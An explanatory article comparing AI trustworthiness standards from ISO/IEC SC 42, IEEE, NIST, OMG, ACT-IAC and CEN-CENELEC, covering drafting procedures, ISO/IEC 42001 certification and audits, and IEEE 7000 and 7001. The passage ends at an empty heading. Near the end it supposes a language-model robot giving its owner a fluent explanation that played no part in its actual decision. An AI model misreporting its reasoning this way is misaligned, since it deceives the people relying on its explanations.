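# Standards for Trustworthy AI: ISO, IEEE, NIST, OMG, ACT-IAC and the European Commission

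## What an AI trustworthiness standard is and how one is made

An AI trustworthiness standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for making an AI system worth relying on, and for checking that it is. Most are voluntary, though a law or contract can make them compulsory. Work on AI-specific standards began before 2020 and now involves several kinds of organisation. ISO and IEC, both international standards organisations, develop AI standards together. IEEE is a professional association of engineers, and the Object Management Group (OMG) is an industry consortium. In the United States, guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, and ACT-IAC, a non-profit that brings officials and companies together. The European Commission requests standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to support the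 EU's AI Act. Only some of the documents these organisations produce are standards in the strict sense, and anyone deciding which to follow needs to know which ones are.

### What "trustworthy" means here

In 2019 an advisory group inside JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, reviewed how other committees used the word "trustworthiness" and proposed a common definition, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026). ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary with the catalogue number TS 5723, adopted that definition almost unchanged. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

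So trustworthiness is relative to somebody's expectations, and good intentions don't count towards it. According to the notes to the definition, verifying includes measuring things and demonstrating them with objective evidence. The vocabulary is for information technology in general, not specifically for AI, and the term can apply to an organisation or a product.

No single test covers everything people expect of a program that ranks job applications for a large employer. The employer expects the best candidates near the top. Applicants expect not to lose out because of their sex or a two-column CV, and a rejected applicant may expect a reason.

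ISO/IEC defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". The second part of that definition matters most for a hiring tool, because there is no record of applicants' true merit. The developer has to accept a substitute, such as the ratings that managers gave to past recruits. If those managers underrated women, a program that reproduces their ratings will be accurate by this definition but also unfair.

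Robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". The developer of a program that ranks CVs can test for it by submitting the same CV in ten formats and checking whether its rank changes. The program could pass that test and still be unfair. To check transparency, someone has to read what the developer discloses and judge whether it is complete and understandable, but a developer can be fully open about a bad method. Standards therefore split trustworthiness into characteristics, each with its own evidence.

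The vocabulary, TS 5723, lists fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness as examples, from accountability to usability. Fairness is not among them. This may surprise readers who come to the subject from AI, but ISO and IEC compiled the vocabulary for all kinds of information technology, mostly from definitions already in their databases. Five of the fifteen terms, including transparency, have two definitions each. The two organisations' AI vocabulary had defined robustness in terms of "any" circumstances, which nobody could verify, so the editors of TS 5723 changed the wording to "a variety of" circumstances.

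### Kinds of document

It is hard to tell from a document's title what a company can do with it. ISO counts test methods, codes of practice, guideline standards and management system standards all as International Standards. In certification, an outside body confirms in writing that somebody meets stated requirements. A guideline standard sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it.

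The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022) distinguishes between a "standard", which has mandatory requirements, a "recommended practice", which presents the procedures that IEEE prefers, and a "guide", which suggests alternatives without a clear recommendation. A standard's requirements are mandatory only for those who claim to follow it, and IEEE cannot oblige anyone to make that claim.

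ISO and IEC also publish documents that rank below a full standard, and the current edition of their joint procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026) governs what each type may contain. A technical specification is for a subject still under development, or for a draft that could not win approval as a full standard. It may contain requirements, so in principle a company can conform to one. (TS 5723 is a technical specification, but it is a vocabulary and gives a company nothing to conform to.) A technical report provides information and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so a supplier's claim to conform to one is meaningless. A publicly available specification is for urgent needs. It may contain requirements, but it lapses after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

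Among standards that set requirements, buyers can most easily miss the difference between management system standards and product standards. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. The leading AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, and independent auditors can check compliance with it, as the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) notes. If the maker of the hiring program has a certificate, an auditor has confirmed that the maker has a working system for tasks such as assessing risks and documenting data. The certificate does not show that the program ranks women fairly. That would take a product standard, which would set requirements for the program itself, including which groups to compare, on what data and by which measure. A well-run organisation is presumably more likely to build a decent product, but buyers have to make that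 inference themselves.

A framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is structured voluntary guidance that no standards body has put to a consensus vote. There is no official certificate for following it. A guidance paper, ACT-IAC's usual product, has even less formal standing. It is advice, and its influence depends on who wrote it and who adopts it.

Among these texts, only a law binds people who never agreed to it. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, a law can refer to a standard to explain how to meet the law's requirements, but the standard cannot extend the law. The link is stronger in the EU, where a company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is treated as meeting the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The standard is still voluntary, and a company may prove compliance another way. A purchaser can also make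 a standard, a framework or even a guidance paper binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

### Who the six are

ISO, IEEE and OMG are standards bodies, but they differ in who votes. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and IEC has the same structure. According to ISO, the people who write the drafts serve in working groups as independent experts, not as national delegates. Their countries take part later, when voting starts. In an IEEE project, the voters are either individual engineers or "entities", meaning companies, universities and government bodies, with one vote each.

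OMG is a not-for-profit consortium with open membership, best known for modelling languages that software engineers use. On 1 October 2025 the EDM Association (2025), a trade association for data management, announced that it had acquired OMG's assets. In its tracker of procedural changes, OMG describes itself from that date as an autonomous sub-unit of the association, with a Steering Committee instead of a Board of Directors.

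NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone for ignoring its AI guidance. ACT-IAC (the American Council for Technology and Industry Advisory Council) advises on government technology and has no power to set rules.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then adopt. It can formally request standards to support those laws, but CEN and CENELEC write the standards, through committees of experts from European national standards bodies. An ISO glossary describes European standards, which have "EN" in their number, as mandatory for CEN members. Those members are the national standards bodies, which must adopt the text as a national standard. This duty does not apply to companies.

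### From proposal to publication

At ISO and IEC, a document goes through up to seven stages, the first of which is optional. The ISO/IEC rules set how long most votes last.

1. In the preliminary stage a committee may explore an idea for up to 24 months.
2. At the proposal stage the committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to work and vote, normally have 12 weeks to decide. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and in a larger committee at least five must also nominate experts.
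3. In the preparatory stage a working group of experts writes the working draft.
4. At the committee stage that text becomes a committee draft, and countries comment on it for 8 to 16 weeks, over several rounds if need be.
5. At the enquiry stage all national members vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
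6. At the approval stage the final draft faces a six-week vote under the same thresholds. Technical changes are no longer possible. A draft that passed its enquiry and needs no technical change can skip this vote.
7. Publication follows within six weeks.

Between stages 4 and 5, the committee's chair must judge whether the committee has reached consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. The leadership must hear sustained opponents and try in good faith to resolve their objections, but the opponents have no veto.

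Technical specifications and technical reports are easier to approve than full standards. After drafting, a technical specification needs two thirds of the participating members' votes in one eight-week ballot, and a technical report needs only a simple majority.

A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its single extension of up to a year. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides older than the current rules, gives nine months as the shortest possible route. Work on trustworthiness itself has been slow. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts*, numbered 31303, is meant as a companion to the vocabulary. Work on it began on 28 February 2024, according to the *Information technology* listing from DIN, the German member. The second committee draft went out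 on 16 December 2025, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported that the document had reached the enquiry stage by October 2026. If the 36 months started in February 2024, it has until about February 2027 to reach its final vote without an extension.

IEEE gives a project four years, which it can extend. The work starts once the IEEE Standards Board approves a project authorisation request. The IEEE Standards Association estimates that drafting takes from six months to more than three years, and balloting from six months to more than a year. IEEE forms the balloting group by open invitation, so it can include people who did not draft the standard. Under the *Standards Board Operations Manual*, no single category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days and can stay open for up to 60 more if fewer than 75% of the group have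 responded. Shorter repeat ballots follow as the drafters deal with comments. A review committee then checks whether the group followed the procedure, leaving the technical content to the balloters, before the Standards Board gives final approval.

OMG's process is more like a tender. A task force writes a request for proposals, which lists the requirements for the future specification. Companies that want to write the specification sign a letter of intent by a deadline, after which companies can drop out but no new ones can join. They submit a first text and then a revised one. In the procedure OMG describes, the task force, an Architecture Board, a technology committee and the Board of Directors then vote on the result in turn. The Steering Committee has now taken the Board of Directors' place. A second task force fixes faults found while members are building products based on the text,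 and the corrected version goes through all four votes again. Each request has its own timetable, and the dates often move, so there is no typical total time. An OMG notice archived in 2008 gave eight weeks as normal for the technology committee's vote alone.

NIST staff publish a draft, invite comments from anyone, revise the text and issue it without a vote when they judge it ready. The process took about 18 months for NIST's AI risk framework, from a public request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. ACT-IAC has the simplest process, in which volunteers from agencies and companies write a paper and the organisation releases it.

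The process at CEN and CENELEC resembles ISO's. A committee writes a draft, national members comment and vote on it in a public enquiry, and they then vote formally on the final text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this process for AI Act standards by allowing a draft that passes its enquiry to be published without the formal vote. They also had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. ISO lets a draft skip its last vote only if it needs no technical changes, whereas CEN and CENELEC leave changes proposed in the enquiry for the next version, which the committee is to start right after publication. The first edition may therefore contain faults that national members have already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and adopted it to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, some three and a half years after the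 Commission requested them in May 2023.

The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* reduces all such procedures to six common stages. Five are enough to compare these bodies, and most documents never reach the fifth.

| Stage | ISO/IEC | IEEE | OMG | NIST | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | New work item proposal | Project authorisation request | Request for proposals | Request for information | Commission request, then a work item |
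| In draft | Working draft, committee draft | Working group draft | First and revised submissions | Staff draft | Committee's draft |
| Out for vote or comment | Enquiry, then final vote | Ballot and repeat ballots | Four votes, held twice | Public comment, no vote | Enquiry, then formal vote (waived for some AI standards) |
| Published | International Standard | IEEE standard | Formal specification | Framework | European standard (EN) |
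| Given legal effect | Only through a law or contract | Only through a law or contract | Only through a law or contract | Only through a law or contract | Citation in the EU's Official Journal |

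## ISO and IEC: the international committee on AI

ISO and IEC write their AI standards through one joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its parent committee, JTC 1, voted to create it at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. At that first meeting, members added societal concerns to the programme of work in response to comments on the plan from ISO's technical management board. SC 42 also took over JTC 1's work on big data, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

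The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat, which organises meetings and ballots. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also from the United States. He has held the post from the start, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027.

### Members, groups and votes

By September 2025 the committee had 75 national members, of which 49 were participating members and 26 were observers. About a third of the 75 were from developing countries. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. If all 49 participating members vote and nobody abstains, a new project needs 33 votes. Most disagreements seem to end before a plenary vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 resolutions from the October 2024 meeting, all unanimous except where noted.

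More than 800 experts draft SC 42's standards. The committee has five working groups of its own, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases, and computational approaches. It shares six more with other committees, on software testing, health, functional safety (whether a machine's protective functions work when needed), language processing, conformity assessment, and finance. Another shared group, on governance, disbanded in 2022 after finishing ISO/IEC 38507, a guide for company boards.

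Countries compete for influence over the drafts. China's market regulator says China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The regulator counts 29 as foundational, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 as sector-specific. Xinhua does not name the committees involved, so SC 42's share of the total is unclear. A country that leads a project strongly influences the first draft but still needs other countries' votes.

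### From 6 documents to 43

ISO listed six published SC 42 documents in December 2020. Five were about big data, the subject SC 42 had inherited, and one was about AI. The figures for 2023 come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024), and those for 2025 come from the business plan. The 2026 figures come from a line-by-line count of ISO's online catalogue as of June.

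| Date | Published | In progress | Participating members | Observing members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 16 |
| October 2023 | 20 | 39 | 37 | 23 |
| September 2025 | 40 | 61 | 49 | 26 |
| June 2026 | 43 | 49 | not counted | not counted |

The fall from 61 projects to 49 is too large for new publications to explain. The committee may have included early studies that the catalogue leaves out, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable.

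The number of publications also overstates how much a company could comply with. Of the 43, 22 are full International Standards, 7 are technical specifications and 14 are technical reports, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue from an online seller of standards, and BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the UK committee that follows SC 42's work. Nobody can conform to a technical report, which rules out a third of the publications. Several of the full standards contain only guidance or vocabulary.

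### What the trustworthiness documents are for

The table sorts the main documents by the job they do. The stages are those in ISO's catalogue in June 2026.

| Job | Document | Type | Year | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 22989 | Standard | 2022 | Published; amendment on generative AI past its enquiry vote |
| Overview of trustworthiness | TR 24028 | Technical report | 2020 | Published |
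| Robustness of neural networks | TR 24029-1 | Technical report | 2021 | Published |
| | 24029-2 | Standard | 2023 | Published |
| | 24029-3 | Standard | none yet | Past its enquiry vote |
| Explainability | TS 6254 | Technical specification | 2025 | Published |
| Transparency | 12792 | Standard | 2025 | Published |
| Data quality | 5259, parts 1 to 5 | Standards | 2024–2025 | Published |
| | TR 5259-6 | Technical report | 2026 | Published |
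| Quality model | 25059 | Standard | 2023 | Published; second edition past its enquiry vote |
| Impact assessment | 42005 | Standard | 2025 | Published |
| Logging | 24970 | Standard | none yet | Final draft |

ISO/IEC 22989 defines the AI vocabulary that the other documents rely on. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make it free, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). TR 24028 was the committee's first publication on AI itself. It surveys ways to build trust, such as transparency and human control, along with common engineering mistakes, threats and remedies. It also covers how to assess qualities such as reliability, safety and privacy.

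The 24029 series has the most mathematics. Part 1 describes existing methods for assessing how robust a neural network is. Part 2 is about formal methods, which prove a property instead of testing it on examples. Take a network f and a known input x. A proof might establish that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In words, no input within a distance ε of x changes the network's answer. For the CV-ranking program, x would be the list of numbers that represents one CV, and f might be the decision whether to shortlist it. The standard covers how to select, apply and manage such proofs, but the developer has to choose ε. If ε is tiny, the proof is easy but not very useful. Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods, which estimate from samples how often the answer changes.

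Explainability and transparency have separate documents because they meet different needs. TS 6254 describes methods for explaining what a system did. The right method depends on who is asking. A rejected applicant wants a reason in plain words, while an engineer may want to know how much weight the program gave to gaps in employment. ISO/IEC 12792 covers disclosure. It provides a structured list of the information that different people may need about a system, so that suppliers and buyers can work from the same headings.

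In the data quality series, part 2 defines characteristics that a developer can measure, and part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality. The remaining parts cover terminology, working processes, oversight by senior management and ways to display the results. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts an older software quality model to AI. It gives developers a list of qualities, including robustness and transparency, that they can use to check their own requirements for gaps.

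ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance on when and how to assess the ways an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, and on what to record. Other guidance covers risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and bias (TR 24027 and TS 12791).

ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, covers the records a system keeps of its own operation. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft contains requirements for recording events and a common model for the information in the logs. The standard's progress shows how the stages work in practice. The enquiry vote on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, the 12 weeks that the rules allow. Adam Leon Smith, who leads SC 42's side of the joint group on testing, reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that it had become a final draft by early June. With six weeks for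 the last vote and six for publication, the standard could have come out before the end of 2026.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard in this catalogue for certifying an organisation's AI management. SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020, and ISO and IEC published the text in December 2023. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses products containing AI, so both the company that builds a diagnostic tool and the hospital that buys it can seek certification.

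The first three of the standard's ten clauses cover scope, references and terms. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which use the same headings as ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality. A company that already has such a system can add AI to it. Together, clauses 4 to 10 form a plan-do-check-act cycle.

Clauses 4 to 6 cover planning. Under clause 4 the organisation works out its role (whether it develops, supplies or uses AI), who has a stake in its systems and which activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Under clause 6 the organisation sets objectives, assesses its AI risks and decides how to treat them. It must also assess the possible consequences of its systems for individuals, groups and societies, and the guidance in 42005 helps with this. Without this assessment,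 a company could list only the risks to itself, such as fines, and overlook the effects on other people, such as applicants its program rejects.

Clauses 7 and 8 cover the "do" stage of the cycle. Clause 7 covers resources, skilled staff, communication and documents. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out its plans and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 covers checking, through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management. Under clause 10, the organisation acts on what it found by correcting failures, looking for their causes and improving the system, and then starts the cycle again.

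These clauses could fit almost any management system. Most of the material specific to AI is in Annex A, which lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risks, in nine areas.

| Area in Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Write an AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data and tools a system uses |
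| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Test a system and set criteria for the tests |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | Keep to a system's intended use |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

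Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Two shorter annexes list possible objectives and sources of risk, and discuss how to use the standard in particular sectors.

An organisation starts from its own risks and chooses controls to treat them, including any it designs itself. It then compares its choices with the 38 controls in Annex A to see whether it has missed anything, but it does not have to adopt them all. In a statement of applicability, it records the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including or leaving out each one in the annex. The hospital that only buys AI might exclude several controls on development, while a software company would have trouble justifying the exclusion of testing.

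### The audit and the auditors

An outside certification body carries out the audit under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. In the first of two stages, auditors read the main documents, including the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the organisation is ready. They also check that it is carrying out internal audits and management reviews. In the second stage, they interview staff, watch them work and sample records to find out whether staff do what the documents describe.

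Auditors record any failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A major nonconformity, which casts doubt on whether the management system works, blocks the certificate until the organisation has fixed it and the certification body has verified the fix. A minor one requires only an acceptable plan to fix it. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. It covers only the activities the organisation put in scope under clause 4, so a buyer should check that the scope includes the product they are considering.

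ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard because an auditor experienced in factory quality systems may know nothing about training data. Certification bodies must show that the people who audit and decide on certificates have the necessary knowledge, and the standard also has rules on how much time to allow for an audit. In its business plan, SC 42 names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas in which AI poses unusual difficulties for auditors. Accreditation bodies can use 42006 when they assess certification bodies.

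ISO and IEC published 42006 in July 2025, about 19 months after the standard it supports. Certifiers who audited companies in between had no finished international rules on AI expertise, so buyers have reason to ask whether the body that issued an early certificate has since met 42006's requirements.

### One control, from policy to evidence

Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, requires an organisation that adopts it to define and document how it will test its AI systems, and to specify criteria for using those tests. Suppose the maker of the CV-ranking program applies for certification.

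The company's AI policy promises that the program will not disadvantage applicants because of their sex. In the risk assessment, staff note that the program learned from managers' ratings of past recruits and that those managers may have underrated women. The impact assessment describes the harm to applicants, who could lose interviews without knowing why. The company marks A.6.2.4 as applicable and cites this risk as the reason.

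The next step is a written procedure. Before each release, an engineer runs the program on a fixed set of past applications and compares women's share of the top 100 places with their share of all qualified applicants. If the gap is more than five percentage points, the release must wait. The product manager signs the result.

The auditor asks for a list of the past year's releases and picks three. For each, the company must produce the test plan, results and signature, all dated before the release. One of the three shows a gap of eight points, so the auditor looks for proof that the company held the release back, found the cause and tested again. If the company released the program anyway, it broke its own procedure and the auditor records a nonconformity. The auditor may also ask the engineer to explain the test, because a signed form is weak evidence if nobody understands it.

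The company chose the five-point limit itself. A competitor could choose fifteen points, document a reason, follow its procedure and receive the same certificate. The auditor can object if the limit has no connection to the company's policy or risk assessment, but 42001 contains no figure to compare it with.

### Processes, measures and thresholds

One criticism of SC 42's catalogue is that it covers process well but sets few measurable thresholds. The scope statements on iTeh Standards' page are good evidence for this. The scope of TR 24028 excludes "the specification of levels of trustworthiness". Part 3 of the data quality series sets requirements for managing data quality, but its scope excludes "a detailed process, methods or metrics".

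But the criticism confuses measures with thresholds, and SC 42 has published a fair number of measures. Part 2 of the data quality series is a set of measures. TS 4213, from 2022, specifies measures of how well a system sorts things into categories, such as the share of its positive answers that are correct. The formal methods in 24029-2 produce mathematical proofs, which are stricter evidence than most product tests can offer. Projects on quantifying uncertainty and assessing reliability are under way.

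None of the scope statements in the catalogue mentions a minimum score that a system must reach. Two suppliers can use TS 4213 to calculate their error rates in the same way, which lets a buyer compare them fairly, but the buyer still has to decide whether an error rate of, say, 4% is good enough.

SC 42 explains that its standards are "horizontal", meaning that they apply across all sectors. In its business plan, the committee argues that requirements should follow from the context in which people use a technology. It sees its task as providing a common base of terms, frameworks and management standards. Diab's slides, *AI Overview ISO SC42*, show standards for particular domains building on that base. On this view, a numerical requirement for tumour detection belongs in a medical standard.

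The argument is sound but incomplete. A 4% error rate would be excellent for a film recommender but alarming for a system that decides when to stop a train. Even within hiring, the acceptable gap between groups depends on national law. Dozens of countries can also agree on how to calculate a rate far more easily than on what the rate should be, which is probably a further, practical reason, though the committee does not give it.

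However, the arrangement depends on sector standards, which are being written slowly. In June 2026 the health group's report on applications of AI was still a draft, and it will be only a technical report. The finance group's listed project was a study of which standards the industry needs. The three-part specification on functional safety, a field that has long used numerical targets for failure rates, had reached the committee draft stage. The health group also plans a document on criteria for judging when AI is ready for clinical care, which could come closer to setting a threshold. Until such documents exist, buyers and regulators have to set the numbers themselves.

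SC 42 has begun to prepare for checks on AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC 42007, which had reached the enquiry stage by June 2026, is a guide for people who design schemes to assess AI systems. The committee says such schemes can use ISO/IEC 42006 when they certify products or services. A scheme could include numerical limits, but its designers would have to supply them.

Process standards go out of date more slowly than technical ones. TS 4213 covers classification, the main commercial use of machine learning when the committee wrote it. Its replacement, also at the enquiry stage, will add regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation, but not text generation. A company that deploys a chatbot can follow 42001 as published, because the duty to assess risks and test systems does not depend on the technology.

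### Generative AI and agents

By June 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, SC 42 had not published any document specifically about generative AI, though several were in development. The most advanced were amendments to two existing standards. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) is the draft amendment to the vocabulary standard, 22989, and adds definitions of terms such as "AI model" and "generative AI". The other amendment extends ISO/IEC 23053, which describes the parts of a machine learning system. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a target publication date of 26 October 2026 for it. Both amendments had completed their enquiry votes by June, and the committee had started work on a second amendment to each standard.

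The project most relevant to trustworthiness is TS 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI systems. It was out for comment as a committee draft in June. It is probably the guideline that China's regulator described in November 2026 as a joint effort with several other countries and the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The regulator's examples of the risks were deepfakes and model "poisoning" (corrupting a model through its training data).

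Three other projects had just entered the work programme. They cover the quality of what generative systems produce, the assessment of systems that take a written prompt and return text, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The second would begin to fill the gap that TS 4213 leaves. A related project will define what an AI incident report should contain, so that reports from different companies and countries can be compared.

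Standards for agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, are further behind. None of the 92 published or unfinished documents in the June catalogue has the word "agent" in its title. Some existing projects are relevant, particularly ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight, which was a final draft in June, and three projects on teams of people and machines. In the 2025 business plan, the data working group listed data management for agents as a topic for the next 12 months, and the group on use cases planned to look for possible projects on agents within 36 months. The group on computational approaches tentatively listed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks) for five or more years ahead. If a project for a full standard on agents were approved at the beginning of 2027, it could take until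 2030 to reach its final vote without needing an extension.

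## IEEE: standards for ethical design and a method for scoring trustworthiness

SC 42 built its AI standards mostly by extending existing standards on management, risk and quality, whereas IEEE began with ethics. Its global initiative on autonomous and intelligent systems produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long book of principles and recommendations published as drafts in 2016 and 2017 and as a first edition in 2019. The principles include human rights, wellbeing, transparency and accountability, and they led to the IEEE 7000 series of standards. IEEE developed the first of these standards alongside the book. It authorised the IEEE 7000 project on 30 June 2016 (IEEE, 2021), about six months before the first draft of the book.

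A company cannot comply with a book like this. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) compared it with ethics texts from the EU and the OECD and found that its wording varied from "must" to "advisable". The paper also argued that such principles give little help when they conflict, for example when a measure harms a few individuals but benefits the wider population. The book acknowledges that its principles may lean towards Western ethics. It discusses other traditions, such as Buddhism, Shinto and Ubuntu (an African ethic that puts relationships before the individual), but gives no guidance on what to do when traditions disagree.

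IEEE 7000 avoids the problem by standardising a procedure. Each project identifies and ranks its own values, so engineers in different countries can follow the same standard without first agreeing on a shared list of values.

### Individuals, companies and countries

The national bodies that vote at ISO and IEC typically have a government mandate to represent more of society than industry alone, according to Lewis, Filip and Pandit in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*. In the IEEE 7000 project, by contrast, people took part as individuals. The front matter of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the edition that ISO later adopted, lists 43 members of the working group and 77 people who voted on the text, with 18 people on both lists. The working group replied to more than a thousand comments over three ballots, according to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*,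 and IEEE's Standards Board approved the seventh draft in June 2021.

Under this arrangement, an engineer who dislikes a draft can vote against it, whereas at ISO they would have to persuade a national body to do so. But nobody in the IEEE group had the job of speaking for a country's consumers or trade unions, and IEEE reviews its drafts only in English. In P8000.1, IEEE's project on scoring trustworthiness, the voters are organisations instead of individuals.

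### IEEE 7000, from values to design

IEEE 7000-2021 applies to any system, with or without AI. An organisation that follows it has to involve a wide group of stakeholders, give the work enough time and money, and have the support of its senior leaders. The organisation also appoints a "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering and guides the team but is not solely responsible for ethics.

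Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the method in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* using the example of an app that tracks the location of older customers inside a fashion shop. Both helped write the standard, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of its working group.

The team starts with the context. It describes how the app would work in a real shop and identifies the people it would affect, such as customers and sales staff. Then the team and those stakeholders look for values by answering three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy:

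- What would the system affect, for better or worse, if many people used it? (utilitarianism)
- How would it change the character of those people in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which principles does it touch that the team considers important enough to preserve in society? (duty ethics)

A fourth question can come from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition.

The answers depend on how the team looks for them. One group of students in Vienna read a standard list of ethical principles and concluded that privacy was the main issue for the shop. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, who cared most about getting help quickly and were willing to share their location to get it. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that ready-made lists bias the search. The comparison is weak evidence for that and better evidence for talking to customers, because only the second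 group visited the shop.

Stakeholders usually describe a value only in part. They might object to the shop selling their data but never mention how long it keeps the data. So the team uses the law and philosophical writing to fill the gaps, and groups the results under "core values" such as helpfulness and privacy.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values using the standard's seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether the organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines. In the shop, privacy might move up the ranking because data protection law requires it. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that the method does not treat values as trade-offs. That seems too optimistic, because even with a ranking, the team must still decide how long to keep location data if a longer history makes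 the app more helpful but protects customers less.

The team should pick it in the next step, when turning each value into "ethical value requirements". These should be specific enough to test, and the team records them in a value register. Some lead to a design feature, while others need a decision from management. In risk-based design, the team works out what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and chooses measures to prevent it. The table follows two values through to the design. The two-minute limit and the consent screen are illustrations, and the rest comes from Spiekermann and Winkler's example.

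| Step | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What it means here | Quick access to sales staff | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Staff reach the customer within two minutes | A layperson can find and understand the information at once |
| Management decision | Hire enough staff to answer calls | Be open with customers about data |
| Design feature | A big green help button | A short consent screen before tracking starts |

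An engineer who wants to remove the green button can trace it up the column and see which value its removal would undermine. After launch, a manager can follow the column down. If staff take ten minutes to arrive, the app has failed on helpfulness even though the button works, and the team should revisit the requirement. A separate process, transparency management, runs alongside all these steps so that stakeholders can learn what the team decided and why.

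The method produces many values. In three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 each. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students listed 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits. These figures are good evidence that the search is thorough, but little evidence about whether the finished products treat people better. Testing that would require comparing products built with the method and without it. IEEE also notes in the front matter that following the standard does not by itself mean complying with the law.

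### IEEE 7001: transparency for different audiences

IEEE 7000 leaves each team to define transparency for its own system, while IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, provides a scale. The scale has separate levels for five audiences: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses in disputes. Levels run from 0, for no transparency, up to 5. These are the levels for users, illustrated with a robot that helps an older person at home.

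| Level | What users get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios | A clear manual |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulated robot to practise on |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | Why the robot stopped in the hallway |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | What the robot would do if its owner fell |
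| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A commentary that gets shorter as the owner learns |

An accident investigator needs a reliable recording of what the robot sensed and decided, so manuals and commentaries are of little use. The robot could therefore reach level 4 for its owner but only level 1 for investigators. A developer can use the scale before building a system, to specify the level each audience needs, or afterwards, to assess what it provides. Few people want a vacuum cleaner to explain its actions continuously, so level 5 is not always the right target.

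The scale works because an assessor can check whether a feature exists. It is less useful for checking whether a robot's explanations are true. A robot that runs on a language model might give its owner a fluent reason that had no part in its decision and still have the feature that level 3 requires.

### The rest of the catalogue

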